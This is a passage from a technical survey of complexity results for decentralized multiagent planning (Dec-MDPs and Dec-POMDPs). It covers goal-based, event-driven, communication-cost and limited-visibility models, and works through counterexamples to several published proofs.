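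A restricted class called unique games is almost as hard to approximate. In these games, for each pair of observations, each action of one agent has exactly one acceptable reply from the other. The Unique Games Conjecture stated that, with enough actions, it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which the agents can satisfy nearly all conditions from those in which they can satisfy almost none. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026.

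All of this concerns fractions of the optimal value. The weights can make individual rewards much larger than the best expected total, so the argument does not rule out planners whose error is small compared with the largest possible reward.

### One goal and a deadline

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for polynomial cases among problems with goals. In these problems, the process ends at a deadline T, and the team receives a reward if the global state is then a goal state. Every action has a cost, except that an agent that has reached its part of a goal can wait there at no cost. Planning for general Dec-MDPs remains NEXP-complete even with goals, because the process in the tiling reduction can end in a goal state when the agents' answers are consistent.

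Goldman and Zilberstein state that planning is P-complete when transitions and observations are independent, there is a single goal, and every action except waiting has the same cost. They argue that each agent should minimise its expected number of steps to its own part of the goal, which is an ordinary MDP. Abandoning the goal never helps, since all other actions cost just as much and earn no reward.

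A small example that is not in their paper shows a gap in this argument. Suppose agent 2 is already at its goal, and agent 1 has five steps to reach its own. Each step costs 1 and the goal reward is 100. A risky route takes one step with probability 0.9 and 20 steps otherwise, while a safe route always takes five. The risky route is faster on average, with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 steps, but it is worth less:

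- Risky route: 0.9 × (100 − 1) − 0.1 × 5 = 88.6
- Safe route: 100 − 5 = 95

Minimising the expected number of steps is therefore not the same as maximising the value when there is a deadline. Arriving very early lowers the average but saves the team only a few steps, while the team loses the whole reward if an agent is late.

The algorithm that goes with the proof gives each agent a local reward R for reaching its part of the goal. In the example, the risky route is worth 0.9R − 1.4 and the safe route R − 5, so the agent chooses correctly only if R is greater than 36, although Goldman and Zilberstein say that any value of R will do.

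Setting R to the team's actual reward does not always work either. Suppose both agents face this choice of routes and the goal reward is 37. An agent planning alone prefers the safe route, which is worth 32, to the risky one, which is worth 31.9. If both take the safe route, the team earns 37 − 10 = 27. If both take the risky route, both arrive in time with probability 0.81 and each loses 1.4 on average, so the team earns 0.81 × 37 − 2.8 = 27.17. An agent has less reason to give up reward for a safe arrival if its partner may not arrive, so the two MDPs are not really separate.

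The published algorithm is therefore not optimal for every single-goal problem, and the proof does not establish that this case is in P. The algorithm does work if each agent has a policy that, at every step up to the deadline, is at least as likely as any other to have reached the goal. The grid robots satisfy this condition when they have one fixed meeting place. All their moves succeed with the same probability, so a route with the fewest moves is both the fastest on average and the most likely to be completed in time.

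Without this condition, a planner can still come close to the optimum in polynomial time. If agent 2 arrives in time with probability q, agent 1 faces an MDP with a goal reward of q times the team's reward. The planner can try q = 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, solve agent 1's MDP for each value, compute agent 2's best response to the resulting policy, and keep the best pair of policies. One of these values is within 0.0005 of agent 2's probability of arriving in time under an optimal joint policy. Using it instead of the exact probability reduces the team's expected reward by at most 0.05% of the goal reward.

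### Several goals

When there are several possible meeting places, an agent may do better to change its destination after a delay. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore add a condition called "no benefit to change local goals". For each goal, the planner computes a separate policy for each agent to reach it, evaluates the pair, and selects the goal i with the best pair. The condition requires that neither agent could gain by switching to its policy for another goal while the other continues towards i.

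For agent 1, let α_jk(s₁) be the probability of ending at its part of goal k if it follows its policy for goal j from local state s₁, and let c_j(s₁) be the expected cost. Let β_ik be the probability that agent 2 ends at its part of goal k if it follows its policy for goal i from the start. With J_k for the reward of goal k, the condition is

Σ_k α_ik(s₁) · β_ik · J_k − c_i(s₁) ≥ Σ_k α_jk(s₁) · β_ik · J_k − c_j(s₁)

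for every other goal j and every local state s₁ that agent 1 can reach while heading for i. The same must hold with the agents' roles reversed. Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that the selected pair is then optimal and that planning is P-complete.

This conclusion does not follow, because the condition covers only one agent switching at a time. Suppose two robots can meet at A or B for a reward of 100. They have two decisions, and each action subtracts 1 from the total reward. The first step takes each robot, independently and with equal probability, to a cell near A or a cell near B. From there, a robot can reach the nearer place with certainty and the farther one with probability 0.1.

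If both robots always head for A, each arrives with probability 0.55, so they meet with probability 0.3025 and the plan is worth 30.25 − 4 = 26.25. A robot that finds itself near B does not gain by switching alone, because it has a 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 chance of meeting its partner if it continues towards A and no chance if it goes to B. The condition therefore holds for this plan and, by symmetry, for the plan to meet at B. But if each robot instead heads for whichever place is nearer to it, they meet with probability 1/2, and the plan is worth 50 − 4 = 46.

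Without the condition, problems with many goals are NP-complete even if all actions cost the same. The team problem has this form. Each agent's second action takes it to a local state that records its observation and answer, and the goal states are the combinations of local states with acceptable answers. All policies have the same total cost, but the planner still has to find two rules whose answers always fit together.

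## Proofs that small relaxations bring the full difficulty back

The drop from NEXP-complete to NP-complete requires independent transitions, independent observations and joint full observability together. Allen and Zilberstein examined three models that restrict how agents interact in other ways and proved that each is still NEXP-complete. All three are special cases of the Dec-POMDP, so they belong to NEXP. To prove hardness, they adapted the tiling reduction of 2002, in which each agent receives a cell's position bit by bit, names a tile and then repeats the bits. Allen's *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* (2009) gives the constructions in full.

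In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, an agent gains nothing by remembering its past. But each of the three models allows some interaction that can record one agent's answers in the other's part of the state, which is enough to make memory useful again.

### Independent rewards alone

The first model is the reverse of the NP-complete case: the team's reward is a sum of local rewards, but transitions and observations may depend on both agents. Allen gives the example of city traffic, where the total reward can be the sum of a score for each vehicle's travel time, even though the vehicles delay each other.

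This condition restricts very little, because one agent's local state can contain a record of what the other has done. In the tiling problem, Allen puts agent 2's tile choice into agent 1's local state. Agent 1's local reward can then depend on both tiles, while agent 2's depends only on whether agent 2 repeats its selected bit correctly. The two rewards sum to 0 exactly when the original reward was 0, so the team still needs a consistent tiling. The agents observe the same things as before, so agent 1 still cannot see which of its bits the process will check, even though that information is now part of its local state.

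### Events that affect the partner

In the second model, which Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein introduced in 2004, each agent knows its own local state and the rewards again add up. The agents interact through a list of dependencies. Each dependency links an event for one agent to certain actions of the other. An event means that the agent makes one of a specified set of local transitions, which can happen at most once in a run. The next local state of agent 2 then has probability

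P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂, b),

where b is 1 if the relevant event has occurred and 0 if it has not. Agent 2 learns b after acting. For example, a rover may be able to drill at a site only after another rover has cleared it. Allen points out that such dependencies can express common relations in TAEMS, a language for describing tasks that several practical systems use.

Because rewards are local, the process cannot directly compare agent 1's answer with a bit that only agent 2 can see. Allen solves this by splitting each step of the echo phase into four:

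1. Agent 2 repeats a bit of its cell.
2. Agent 1 repeats a bit of its own cell, and a dependency copies agent 2's answer into agent 1's local state.
3. Another dependency copies agent 1's answer into agent 2's local state. Agent 1 incurs a penalty if agent 2's answer was wrong.
4. Agent 2 incurs a penalty if agent 1's answer was wrong, and agent 1's local state records how the cells are related so far.

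Each agent is penalised for the other's mistakes, which makes no difference to a team that maximises the total reward. Finally, agent 2 repeats its tile choice, and further dependencies copy that choice into agent 1's local state. Agent 1's reward function then applies the tile rules. On a 4 × 4 board, the horizon grows from 12 steps to 26.

Two details of this construction need repair. First, it fixes one bit of agent 1's cell in agent 2's local state before agent 1 receives the cell, so agent 1's transitions depend on agent 2's state, which the model does not allow. Agent 1 can instead draw all its bits locally, and a dependency can copy the selected bit into agent 2's state. Second, the construction uses several dependencies at once to copy the tile type, but the model allows only one yes-or-no signal per action. Agent 1 can instead go through the tile types one at a time, with a separate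 dependency for each. These changes keep the problem small and give the agents the same information when they choose their tiles, so the theorem stands.

### When there are few dependencies

Allen and Zilberstein also state an exception, which is that the problem is in NP if the number of dependencies is at most proportional to log |S|, where |S| is the number of global states. Allen's proof adds one yes-or-no variable per dependency to the agents' local states. With d dependencies, this multiplies the number of states by at most 2^d, which is polynomial in |S| if d is proportional to log |S|. A machine can then guess a short table for each agent and check the tables' joint value.

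However, these variables do not record when an event happened, which can matter. Suppose agent 2 unlocks a door at step 1 if it took one route and at step 3 if it took another. If agent 1 tries the door at steps 2 and 4, it finds the door open at step 4 in both cases, but whether the door was open at step 2 reveals agent 2's route, and therefore which later events to expect. Ten dependencies give only 1,024 combinations of yes and no, but about 10¹³ combinations of times if each event can occur at any of 20 steps.

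The argument works if each event can occur at only one fixed step and each agent also records its own events. It works for a constant number of dependencies too, because the number of combinations of times is then polynomial in the horizon. But Allen's proof does not establish the theorem for a logarithmic number of dependencies with arbitrary timing.

Planning is NP-hard even with only a logarithmic number of dependencies between the agents. In the team version of 3-SAT, agent 1 assigns a truth value to a variable and agent 2 names a literal in a clause. For a formula with 100 variables, seven dependencies can copy the variable's number into agent 2's local state, and an eighth can copy agent 1's answer. If the copying happens after agent 2 has named its literal, agent 2's local reward can penalise contradictions without giving agent 2 any useful information. With no dependencies, the problem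 splits into separate MDPs.

### Restricting the partner's actions

The third model, by Guo and Lesser, appears even more restrictive. Each agent has its own transitions and rewards, but the actions available to it depend on the global state. Allen and Zilberstein illustrate this with two people who act independently except that they share a rowboat. If one takes it across the stream, the other can no longer take it. Allen adds a shared workspace to which only one person has the key.

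Guo and Lesser had shown only that planning in this model is NP-hard. To prove it NEXP-complete, Allen and Zilberstein use the available actions to pass on information. Agent 1 can choose only between actions labelled 00 and 10 after agent 2 repeats a 0, and between 01 and 11 after agent 2 repeats a 1. Agent 1 therefore chooses the first digit freely, but agent 2's answer determines the second. Agent 1's transition then stores both digits in its local state. Agent 2's only available action next stores agent 1's answer in the same way. At the end, agent 1's only available action is the tile type that agent 2 chose. The selected bits need the same repair as in the event-driven construction, with a forced action to copy them.

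The rowboat also shows why memory helps when rewards are separate. A person who walks to the stream, finds the boat gone and returns home should not make the trip again. A policy based only on the person's position and the time cannot take into account whether they have already checked.

Allen and Zilberstein describe a policy in this model as a mapping from local states to available actions. Taken literally, this would put the problem in NP for a fixed number of agents, because a machine could guess the short policy tables and evaluate them by calculating the probability of each state at each step. Their NEXP-completeness result therefore has to refer to policies that depend on each agent's own history. Finding the best local-state policy is easier, but that policy may have a lower value.

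### Hidden local states

Goldman and Zilberstein offered only conjectures about two other cases. In the first, transitions and observations are independent but joint full observability fails, for example because a robot's position sensor is noisy. They conjectured that an optimal policy depends on the entire sequence of observations, and left open whether planning is easier than NEXP.

Any single-agent POMDP fits into this class. Agent 1 faces the POMDP, and agent 2 has one local state, one action and one observation. Both independence equations hold, and the team's optimal value is that of the POMDP. Planning is therefore PSPACE-hard, and the latest observation is generally not enough to choose the best action. For example, a robot may have to name which of two corridors it is in, using sensor reports that are each independently correct with probability 0.8. It will be right 80% of the time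 if it follows the latest report and 89.6% of the time if it follows the majority of three reports.

But the agent does not need the exact sequence of observations. With a known initial state, the induction proving that the agents' histories are independent also works for hidden local states. Agent 1 therefore faces a POMDP with its own local states and a reward averaged over agent 2's behaviour, so its belief about its local state is a sufficient statistic. The conjecture is correct in that every past observation can affect this belief, but different sequences can lead to the same belief and the same best action.

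Independence also determines the complexity, by an argument that is not in Goldman and Zilberstein's paper. Let x_t(s₁, a₁) be the probability that agent 1 is in local state s₁ and takes action a₁ at step t, and let y_t(s₂, a₂) be the same for agent 2. The value of a joint policy is

Σ_t Σ x_t(s₁, a₁) · y_t(s₂, a₂) · r(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂),

where the inner sum runs over both agents' local states and actions. A policy may have exponentially many entries, but it affects the value only through this much shorter list of probabilities. A machine can go through agent 1's histories one branch at a time, guess an action for each, add its contribution to x and then forget the branch. It does the same for agent 2 and finally computes the value. This takes only polynomial memory, and by Savitch's theorem an ordinary computer can do the same without guessing and still use only polynomial memory. Planning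 is therefore PSPACE-complete. The method fails for general Dec-POMDPs because the agents' histories can be correlated, so the value does not depend only on separate probabilities for each agent.

A similar argument applies when all agents observe random weather. Each agent then needs its current local state and the weather history to choose its action. A machine can go through the weather histories one branch at a time and guess a small table for each agent at every point, so the problem is in PSPACE.

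Planning with visible local states and weather is also PSPACE-hard. The proof can use the same formulas as the one for POMDPs. The weather sets the "for every" variables and agent 1 sets the "there is" variables. Agent 2 privately draws a clause and must claim that one of its literals is true when that literal's variable comes up. Agent 2 can predict agent 1's choices from the weather and the agreed policy. The team incurs a penalty if the claim is false or agent 2 makes none, so it can guarantee that it avoids penalties if and only if the formula is true. Adding weather to a problem with visible local states raises the complexity from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

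Hidden shared features make planning even harder. They occur in networked distributed POMDPs, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2005 for teams such as sensor networks, where each agent interacts with only a few neighbours. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) describes these models as relying on independent transitions and observations, so they cannot represent tasks such as two robots carrying a chair. If the state consists only of local states, the PSPACE argument applies, because the total reward is a sum over small groups of neighbours.

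But the networked model also allows hidden features that no agent controls, such as the position of a target that several sensors track. Observations of the same target can make the sensors' histories dependent, and planning is then NEXP-complete even for two agents. The hardness follows from the tiling construction of 2000, in which the agents' actions never affect the state, so the whole process that draws the cells can serve as the hidden feature.

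### A single glimpse of the partner

Goldman and Zilberstein's second conjecture is that an optimal policy for a Dec-MDP with independent transitions but dependent observations also depends on the entire sequence of observations. A small example shows why the latest observation is not enough.

Both agents start in a blank local state. After the first decision, a fair coin puts agent 2 in state H or T, where it stays, while agent 1's local state remains blank. Agent 1 sees the result once, before the second decision, and sees only its own blank state before the third. At the third decision, the team earns a reward of 1 if agent 1 correctly names agent 2's state. The team always earns this reward if agent 1 remembers what it saw, but the expected reward is 1/2 if agent 1's action depends only on its latest observation and the time.

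The transitions are independent, and each agent always knows its own local state, so the observations together determine the global state. Only observation independence fails. In larger problems, agents can use what they see of each other to communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein describe robots that agree to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at a certain location, and at another place otherwise.

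With three or more agents, this class is NEXP-complete. The construction that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2000 already contains the proof. In it, a passive third agent observes the entire tiling process. If that process is the third agent's local state, the transitions are independent, because no action affects the process. The two agents that choose tiles have blank local states and observe only the bits of their own cells.

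Planning for two agents is PSPACE-hard, because agent 1 can face any POMDP while a passive agent 2 observes agent 1's local state exactly. The 2002 tiling proof does not show that the two-agent case is NEXP-complete, because the transitions in its construction depend on both agents' answers.

### Structured problems that remain solvable

Planners can exploit the structure of some tasks in which agents affect one another's transitions. In *A Polynomial Algorithm for Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Constraints*, Beynier and Mouaddib (2005) consider missions in which some tasks cannot begin until other agents have finished theirs, so the transitions are not independent. In their example, three robots explore radioactive land, and one of them can take its measurements only after the others have photographed the targets.

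Each robot has a fixed order of tasks and chooses when to start the next one. It solves its own MDP, in which the value of finishing a task late is reduced by what its partners lose by waiting. The method takes polynomial time and can handle large missions. The resulting plan is approximate, so the method does not contradict the hardness of exact planning.

Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, argue that complexity classes give too little information about how much memory a problem requires. They distinguish the information an agent needs to choose its actions from the information needed to calculate expected rewards. In a task where the team pays a penalty until it reaches a goal state, the expected penalty at a given step depends only on the probability of being in that state. An agent cannot base its policy on this probability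 alone, because the probability does not determine how likely the team is to reach the goal at the next step. But a planner can still calculate value from much shorter summaries than the policies use. Reward restrictions can therefore help a planner even when they leave the problem NEXP-complete.

Allen proposed a measure for predicting the difficulty of individual problems, based on how strongly the agents influence the system. The measure correlated with the performance of exact dynamic programming on test problems. Such a correlation can help in choosing a method for a particular problem, but it gives no guarantee for the whole class.

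The table compares exact planning problems with a fixed number of agents, a known initial state and a finite horizon smaller than the number of states. "Independent" means that both transitions and observations are independent, unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Assumptions | Information sufficient for an optimal policy, besides the time | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees the global state | Global state | P-complete |
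| Agents share all observations, but the state is hidden | Shared belief about the global state | PSPACE-complete |
| Independent Dec-MDP, separate rewards | Own local state | P-complete |
| Independent Dec-MDP, joint reward | Own local state | NP-complete |
| The same, with random weather that all agents see | Own local state and the weather so far | PSPACE-complete |
| Independent, hidden local states, joint reward | Belief about own local state | PSPACE-complete |
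| The same, with hidden features that several agents observe | Own history | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions but dependent observations | Own history | NEXP-complete for three or more agents; PSPACE-hard and in NEXP for two |
| Separate rewards, event-driven interactions | Own history | NEXP-complete |
| The same, with logarithmically many dependencies and fixed event times | Own local state and a record of events | NP-complete |
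| Separate rewards and local transitions, state-dependent actions | Own history | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with separate rewards only | Own history | NEXP-complete |
| General Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP | Own history | NEXP-complete |

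## Results on partly shared information

In the problems considered so far, the model fixes what each agent learns. Many teams share some of their information but not all of it. Their members may be able to send messages but incur a penalty for doing so, receive one another's observations late, or see only nearby teammates.

### Messages at a price

Goldman and Zilberstein extend the Dec-MDP with messages. After acting and observing, either agent can start an exchange in which both reveal their latest observations, so both then know the global state. Each exchange subtracts one penalty from the team's reward. If the penalty is the same for every message, no other language does better than one in which agents send their latest observations. This result can fail if penalties differ, because a robot might incur a smaller penalty for sending one coordinate than for sending two.

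When communication is free, the agents lose nothing by exchanging information at every step, since they can ignore what they don't need. The problem then becomes a multiagent MDP, which is P-complete. When messages carry a penalty, planning is at least as hard as it is without messages. Any problem without messages can be turned into one where the penalty for each message is larger than anything the team could gain by sending it. The best plan for the new problem never sends a message, so it also solves the original problem.

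Messages don't make planning harder either. In a general Dec-MDP, one extra bit in the state can mark the steps at which the agents communicate, with messages in place of ordinary actions and observations, so the problem stays NEXP-complete. With independent transitions and observations it stays NP-complete, because the agents start again from a known state after every exchange. Goldman and Zilberstein argue that, until the next exchange, an agent needs only that state, its own local state and the time. It may also need to know when the last exchange took place, since a partner can have moved further in five steps than in one. Adding this to the tables keeps their size polynomial, so the problem is still NP-complete.

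The abstract extends the finding to every class in the paper, but the body leaves open the case where transitions and observations are independent and local states are hidden.

In the example with two private bits, the actions should differ only if both bits are 1. Without communication, the best value is 3/4. Suppose success is worth 1 and each exchange of bits reduces the value by 0.3. Exchanging every time yields 0.7, which is worse than never exchanging. The team does better if agent 1 starts an exchange only when its bit is 1. If agent 1 stays silent, agent 2 knows that the bit is 0, and both choose action 0. The team then always succeeds and exchanges bits only half the time, for a value of 0.85. The planner therefore has to choose when the agents communicate, which determines what they can infer from silence, together with how they act.

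Working out how much information could be worth can be hard even for a single decision-maker. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether there are non-negative payoffs for which perfect information would multiply the best achievable payoff by a given factor.

### Planning the stretches between messages

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, present a planning method in which the agents start afresh after each exchange of information. Each agent follows a local behaviour on its own until one of them starts an exchange. The exchange reveals the global state, and the agents look up the next pair of behaviours for that state. Because both agents know the state whenever they choose behaviours, the problem of choosing them is a multiagent MDP whose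 actions are whole behaviours.

The difficulty comes from the number of behaviours. Goldman and Zilberstein represent each behaviour as a tree with a branch for every local history, which makes the number of behaviours doubly exponential. On a grid with 100 cells, one round of their general search could add 36^(100^(T−1)) nodes. But the agents' histories are independent between exchanges, so the search needs to consider only behaviours that depend on the local state and the time. There are at most about (|Aᵢ| + 1)^(|Sᵢ|·T) of these for each starting point, which is still exponential.

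The practical version takes polynomial time. At each exchange it assigns every agent a goal from a given list and sets the number of steps until the next exchange. Each agent then follows the best single-agent policy for its goal. This restricts the agents' behaviours, and because the time of the next exchange is already set, agents can no longer infer anything from each other's silence.

The test problem has two machines that make boxes and bags of cereal for ten steps. The team gains 1 for every matching pair and loses 1 for each machine's action. When both machines succeed 20% of the time and the penalty for exchanging information is 1, the method scored −19.6 on average, compared with −27.0 for exchanging at every step and −17.0 for exchanging without a penalty. When both succeed 80% of the time and the penalty is 10, it scored −81.8. This cannot be the best score for a plan of this kind,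 because machines that exchanged information only once would lose at most 20 for their actions and 10 for the exchange. Either the search missed the optimum or the published figure is wrong.

A simpler method fixes the local behaviours and chooses only when to communicate, treating the next exchange as if it were the last. In the meeting task on a 10 × 10 grid, the robots head for the midpoint between them and choose a new one after each exchange. If they start 18 moves apart and each move succeeds 80% of the time, they next communicate at step 4 when an exchange costs 0.1, and at step 10 when it costs 1.

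### A coordinator who sees only what everyone knows

Other teams share information by a fixed protocol, for example by broadcasting every observation one step late. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed a general way to plan for such teams. It divides what agent i knows into common information c, which all agents have, and private information pᵢ. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) builds on this method.

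A hypothetical coordinator who sees only c can't choose an action for agent 1 without knowing p₁, but can give it a rule g₁, called a prescription, that assigns an action to every possible value of p₁. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every agent knows c and the agreed plan and can look up its own prescription. The team loses nothing by planning this way, because any policy that maps c and p₁ to an action already contains one prescription for each value of c.

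The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the global state and both agents' private information, the actions are pairs of prescriptions, and the observation z is the information that next becomes common to both agents. The planner can therefore use the same Bellman recursion over beliefs as for a team that shares its histories, with pairs of prescriptions replacing joint actions and z replacing the joint observation.

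Suppose the two robots on the 3 × 3 grid learn each other's position and action one step late. Robot 1 was in the north-west corner and tried to move east, while robot 2 was in the north-east corner and tried to move west. Both know this. Each robot's only private information is whether its own move succeeded. A good prescription for both is to stay if they have reached the cell between the corners and to try again if they have not. If moves succeed 80% of the time, each robot is in that cell after the second attempt with probability 0.96, so they meet there with probability 0.92.

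The planner can solve the whole task by working backwards. At each step after the first, the latest common information consists of one of 81 pairs of positions and one of 25 joint actions, which makes 2,025 cases. In each case, a robot is in one of at most two cells, so it has at most 5² = 25 prescriptions, and the planner compares at most 25² = 625 pairs of prescriptions.

The calculation is small because little information is private. The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of values the private information can take. An agent with five actions and nine possible observations has 5⁹, or about two million, prescriptions if only its latest observation is private. If its last two observations are private, it has 5⁸¹, which is more than 10⁵⁶. If the delay is as long as the horizon, no information becomes common in time to be useful, and the coordinator has to choose a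 complete policy for each agent based on that agent's own history.

Planning can also be hard when the delay is short. Choosing a single pair of prescriptions is the team problem used in the NP-hardness proof for local-state policies, and the dynamic program may have to solve such a problem for every belief it considers.

### Witsenhausen's classes

In the 1970s, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen classified information structures by what later decision-makers know about earlier ones. He counted each agent at each step as a separate decision-maker, so two agents who each make ten decisions count as twenty decision-makers.

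- Classical: each decision-maker knows everything that all earlier ones knew.
- Quasi-classical: each decision-maker knows everything that was known to those earlier ones whose actions can affect its information, directly or indirectly. In the strict version, it also knows their actions.
- Non-classical: every other structure.

A team that shares all observations immediately has a classical information structure. With a one-step delay, the structure is quasi-classical, because an agent's action can affect a teammate's observations only at the next step, and by then the whole team has the information behind the action. With a two-step delay, the teammate may see the effect of an action before it learns what the agent knew. The structure is then generally non-classical, as it is in a Dec-POMDP without sharing, and an action can also serve as a signal that the teammate has to interpret.

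A Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations is quasi-classical even if the agents share no information, provided each remembers its own past, because no agent affects what another observes. Planning for these problems is NP-complete, so a quasi-classical structure does not by itself make planning easy. For linear systems with quadratic costs, however, control theorists can reformulate quasi-classical problems and solve them efficiently, as Liu and colleagues note.

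### Planning what to share

Liu and colleagues study teams that choose at every step what to share in addition to a fixed baseline protocol. Sharing has a cost, and the team maximises its expected reward minus that cost. They prove that planning takes quasipolynomial time, for a fixed permitted error and several baseline protocols, under these assumptions:

1. The baseline protocol is quasi-classical and follows fixed rules. Agents keep the information they have, including their current observation, and anything one agent learns about another's past observations or actions becomes common to all.
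2. The joint observation is informative in the sense of Golowich and colleagues: beliefs that differ lead to noticeably different observations.
3. An agent decides what to share on the basis of common information alone, although what it shares may be private.
4. If an action cannot affect the state, no agent uses it as information later.
5. For every agent, the observations of all the others together have different distributions under any two different beliefs about the state.
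6. The planner can find the best prescriptions for a single control step in polynomial time.

Some of the protocols also need restrictions on the transitions, observations or rewards. Liu and colleagues prove that a team that does not know the model can learn a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using quasipolynomial experience and computing time.

The proof first splits each step into a communication step and a control step. If an agent's information is already common, the proof then adds that agent's actions to the common information. This does not raise the optimal value, because the other agents can already work out those actions from the common information and the agreed policy. The coordinator's belief then depends only on the common information, not on the policies that produced it. The dynamic program therefore doesn't have to distinguish between past policies, and because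 the observations are informative, it can discard all but the recent common information.

Liu and colleagues also prove what can happen without some of these assumptions. None of the hardness results below uses assumption 6.

| Assumption dropped | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| Quasi-classical baseline | PSPACE-hard, even for nearly optimal plans |
| Sharing decisions based on common information | NP-hard |
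| No use of actions that cannot affect the state | NP-hard |
| Informative observations by all the other agents | PSPACE-hard, even for nearly optimal plans |

The two NP-hardness results are weaker evidence for their assumptions than the PSPACE-hardness results. Liu and colleagues say that even a single control step without communication is an NP-hard team problem in general, which is why they need assumption 6.

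The assumptions also exclude some simple teams. Two robots that each see only their own position violate the fifth assumption, because robot 2's observations give no information about robot 1's position. Under the third, the agents with private bits would have to exchange them always or never, rather than only when agent 1 has a 1. If each exchange reduces the reward by 0.3, their best value would fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

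Liu and colleagues used a one-step delay as the baseline and averaged results over 20 random seeds. One task was Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before deciding which door to open. Over ten steps, the team's score after penalties was 3.31 without additional sharing, 3.37 with a penalty of 0.1 per shared item, 3.69 with a penalty of 0.01, and 3.87 with full sharing and no penalty.

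On a 3 × 3 grid, the ten-step score was 0.73 without additional sharing, 1.03 with sharing at the lowest penalty, and only 0.15 with full sharing. Extra information without a penalty cannot lower the optimal value, so the algorithm must have failed to find a good policy under full sharing.

### Agents that see only nearby teammates

Robots avoiding collisions need to know about nearby robots, but perhaps not about distant ones. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) models such teams. Each agent moves independently, by at most one unit of distance per step. Two agents affect each other's rewards only when they are within an interaction radius d of each other. Agents within a larger visibility radius D of each other share their states and can pass information along a chain, so the team divides into groups that change as the agents move.

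Each agent's observations depend on where the others are, so the transitions are independent but the observations are not. Exact planning for this wider class is NEXP-complete with three or more agents. DeWeese and Qu instead study how much the team loses compared with one in which every agent sees the global state. They consider an infinite horizon and discount rewards by a factor λ < 1 per step.

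Agents in different groups are more than D apart. Since each moves at most one unit per step, the distance between them shrinks by at most two. They therefore cannot affect each other's rewards for the next

c = ⌊(D − d)/2⌋

steps. A group that ignores everyone else makes no mistake about rewards during that time, and discounting reduces the importance of what comes later.

DeWeese and Qu derive three policies from this. In the first, each group follows the policy that would be optimal if its members were the only agents. In the second, it plans as if agents that lose contact could never interact again. In the third, it plans only c steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. With M for the largest possible size of the team's reward or penalty in one step, the third policy loses at most

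2M · λ^(c+1) / (1 − λ).

The bounds for the other two are larger by a factor of up to 1/(1 − λ). DeWeese and Qu construct problems in which every policy based only on what the groups currently see loses at least M · λ^(c+2) / (2(1 − λ)). The best upper bound is therefore at most 4/λ times the smallest bound that could hold for every problem.

Every two additional units of visibility D multiply the bound by λ, so the loss decays exponentially at a rate of about λ^(D/2). One corollary gives the rate as λ^D, but the upper bounds don't prove this, and the lower bound rules it out as a general guarantee.

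The decay can be slow. No policy can lose more than 2M/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.95 and d = 1, the third policy's bound is 74% of that maximum for a visibility radius of 11 and 7% for a radius of 101. The bound falls below 1% only when the radius reaches 179.

Limited visibility can reduce the computation needed for planning. If ten agents on 100 cells only meet in pairs, five tables with 10,000 entries each can replace one with 10²⁰. But the computation still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, so planning can become intractable again when many agents gather in one place.

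### Remembering agents that are out of sight

The 2024 policies ignore agents that a group saw earlier but can no longer see. DeWeese and Qu (2025) report in *Thinking Beyond Visibility* that this often caused agents with a small visibility radius to get stuck in simulations, a problem they call penalty jittering. For example, an agent might back away from an obstacle to avoid a penalty, lose sight of it, plan as if it were gone and approach it again.

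The later method plans with a larger radius than the agents have when acting. At each step, a group guesses positions for the agents it cannot see, consistent with what it currently sees, and takes the action that the plan prescribes for that situation. One version keeps estimates of the positions of agents seen earlier and shares them within the group. The three earlier policies are special cases in which a group always assumes that no other agents are nearby.

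DeWeese and Qu prove that every policy of this kind loses at most

M · β · λ^(c−1) / (1 − λ),

where c still depends on the real visibility radius. The published formula omits M, which is correct only for rewards scaled so that M is at most 1. The factor β depends on λ and on the planning radius and horizon. For λ = 0.95 it is about 190, which makes the bound roughly 100 times as large as the best one from 2024. In the example above, it is smaller than the largest possible loss only when the visibility radius is at least 181. The guarantee does not show that memory helps, since it also covers policies that ignore the past.

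In simulations, the version with memory did better than the two earlier policies tested in most of 11 grid tasks, and with a large enough planning radius its agents no longer got stuck. It did worse in a few cases designed to mislead it. If all agents start within view of one another and moves are deterministic, they can calculate where everyone is even after losing contact. Their value then approaches that of a team that sees the global state as the planning radius and horizon grow. The printed proposition omits the condition that moves are deterministic, but the argument for it requires this.

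DeWeese and Qu also extend the bound to agents that affect one another's movements within the interaction radius, as when a collision stops both. The exponential decay remains, but β grows in proportion to the number of agents. A team without independent transitions can therefore still come close to the fully observed optimum if its members see far enough beyond the distance at which they interact.

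## Experiments with planners that search local-state policies

If each agent needs only its local state and the time to choose an action, a planner can search short tables instead of policies over histories. Finding the best tables is still NP-hard, so existing planners for this class also rely on something else, such as having few joint rewards or a quick way to discard bad plans.

### The coverage set algorithm

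Becker and colleagues designed their algorithm for teams whose rewards are mostly local. In their example, three rovers explore neighbouring areas with seven sites, three of which lie on borders where two rovers can collect data. Each rover earns a local reward for its own data, and a short list of joint rewards adjusts the total if two rovers collect at the same site. The adjustment is positive at one border site and cancels one rover's entire reward at another.

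Each joint reward consists of one event per rover and an amount c, which the team receives if both events occur. The event "rover 1 collects data at site 4" covers every local transition by which this can happen, whatever the time of day, and it can occur at most once in a run. With several joint rewards, numbered by k, a pair of policies is worth

V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂) + Σ_k c_k · p_k · x_k,

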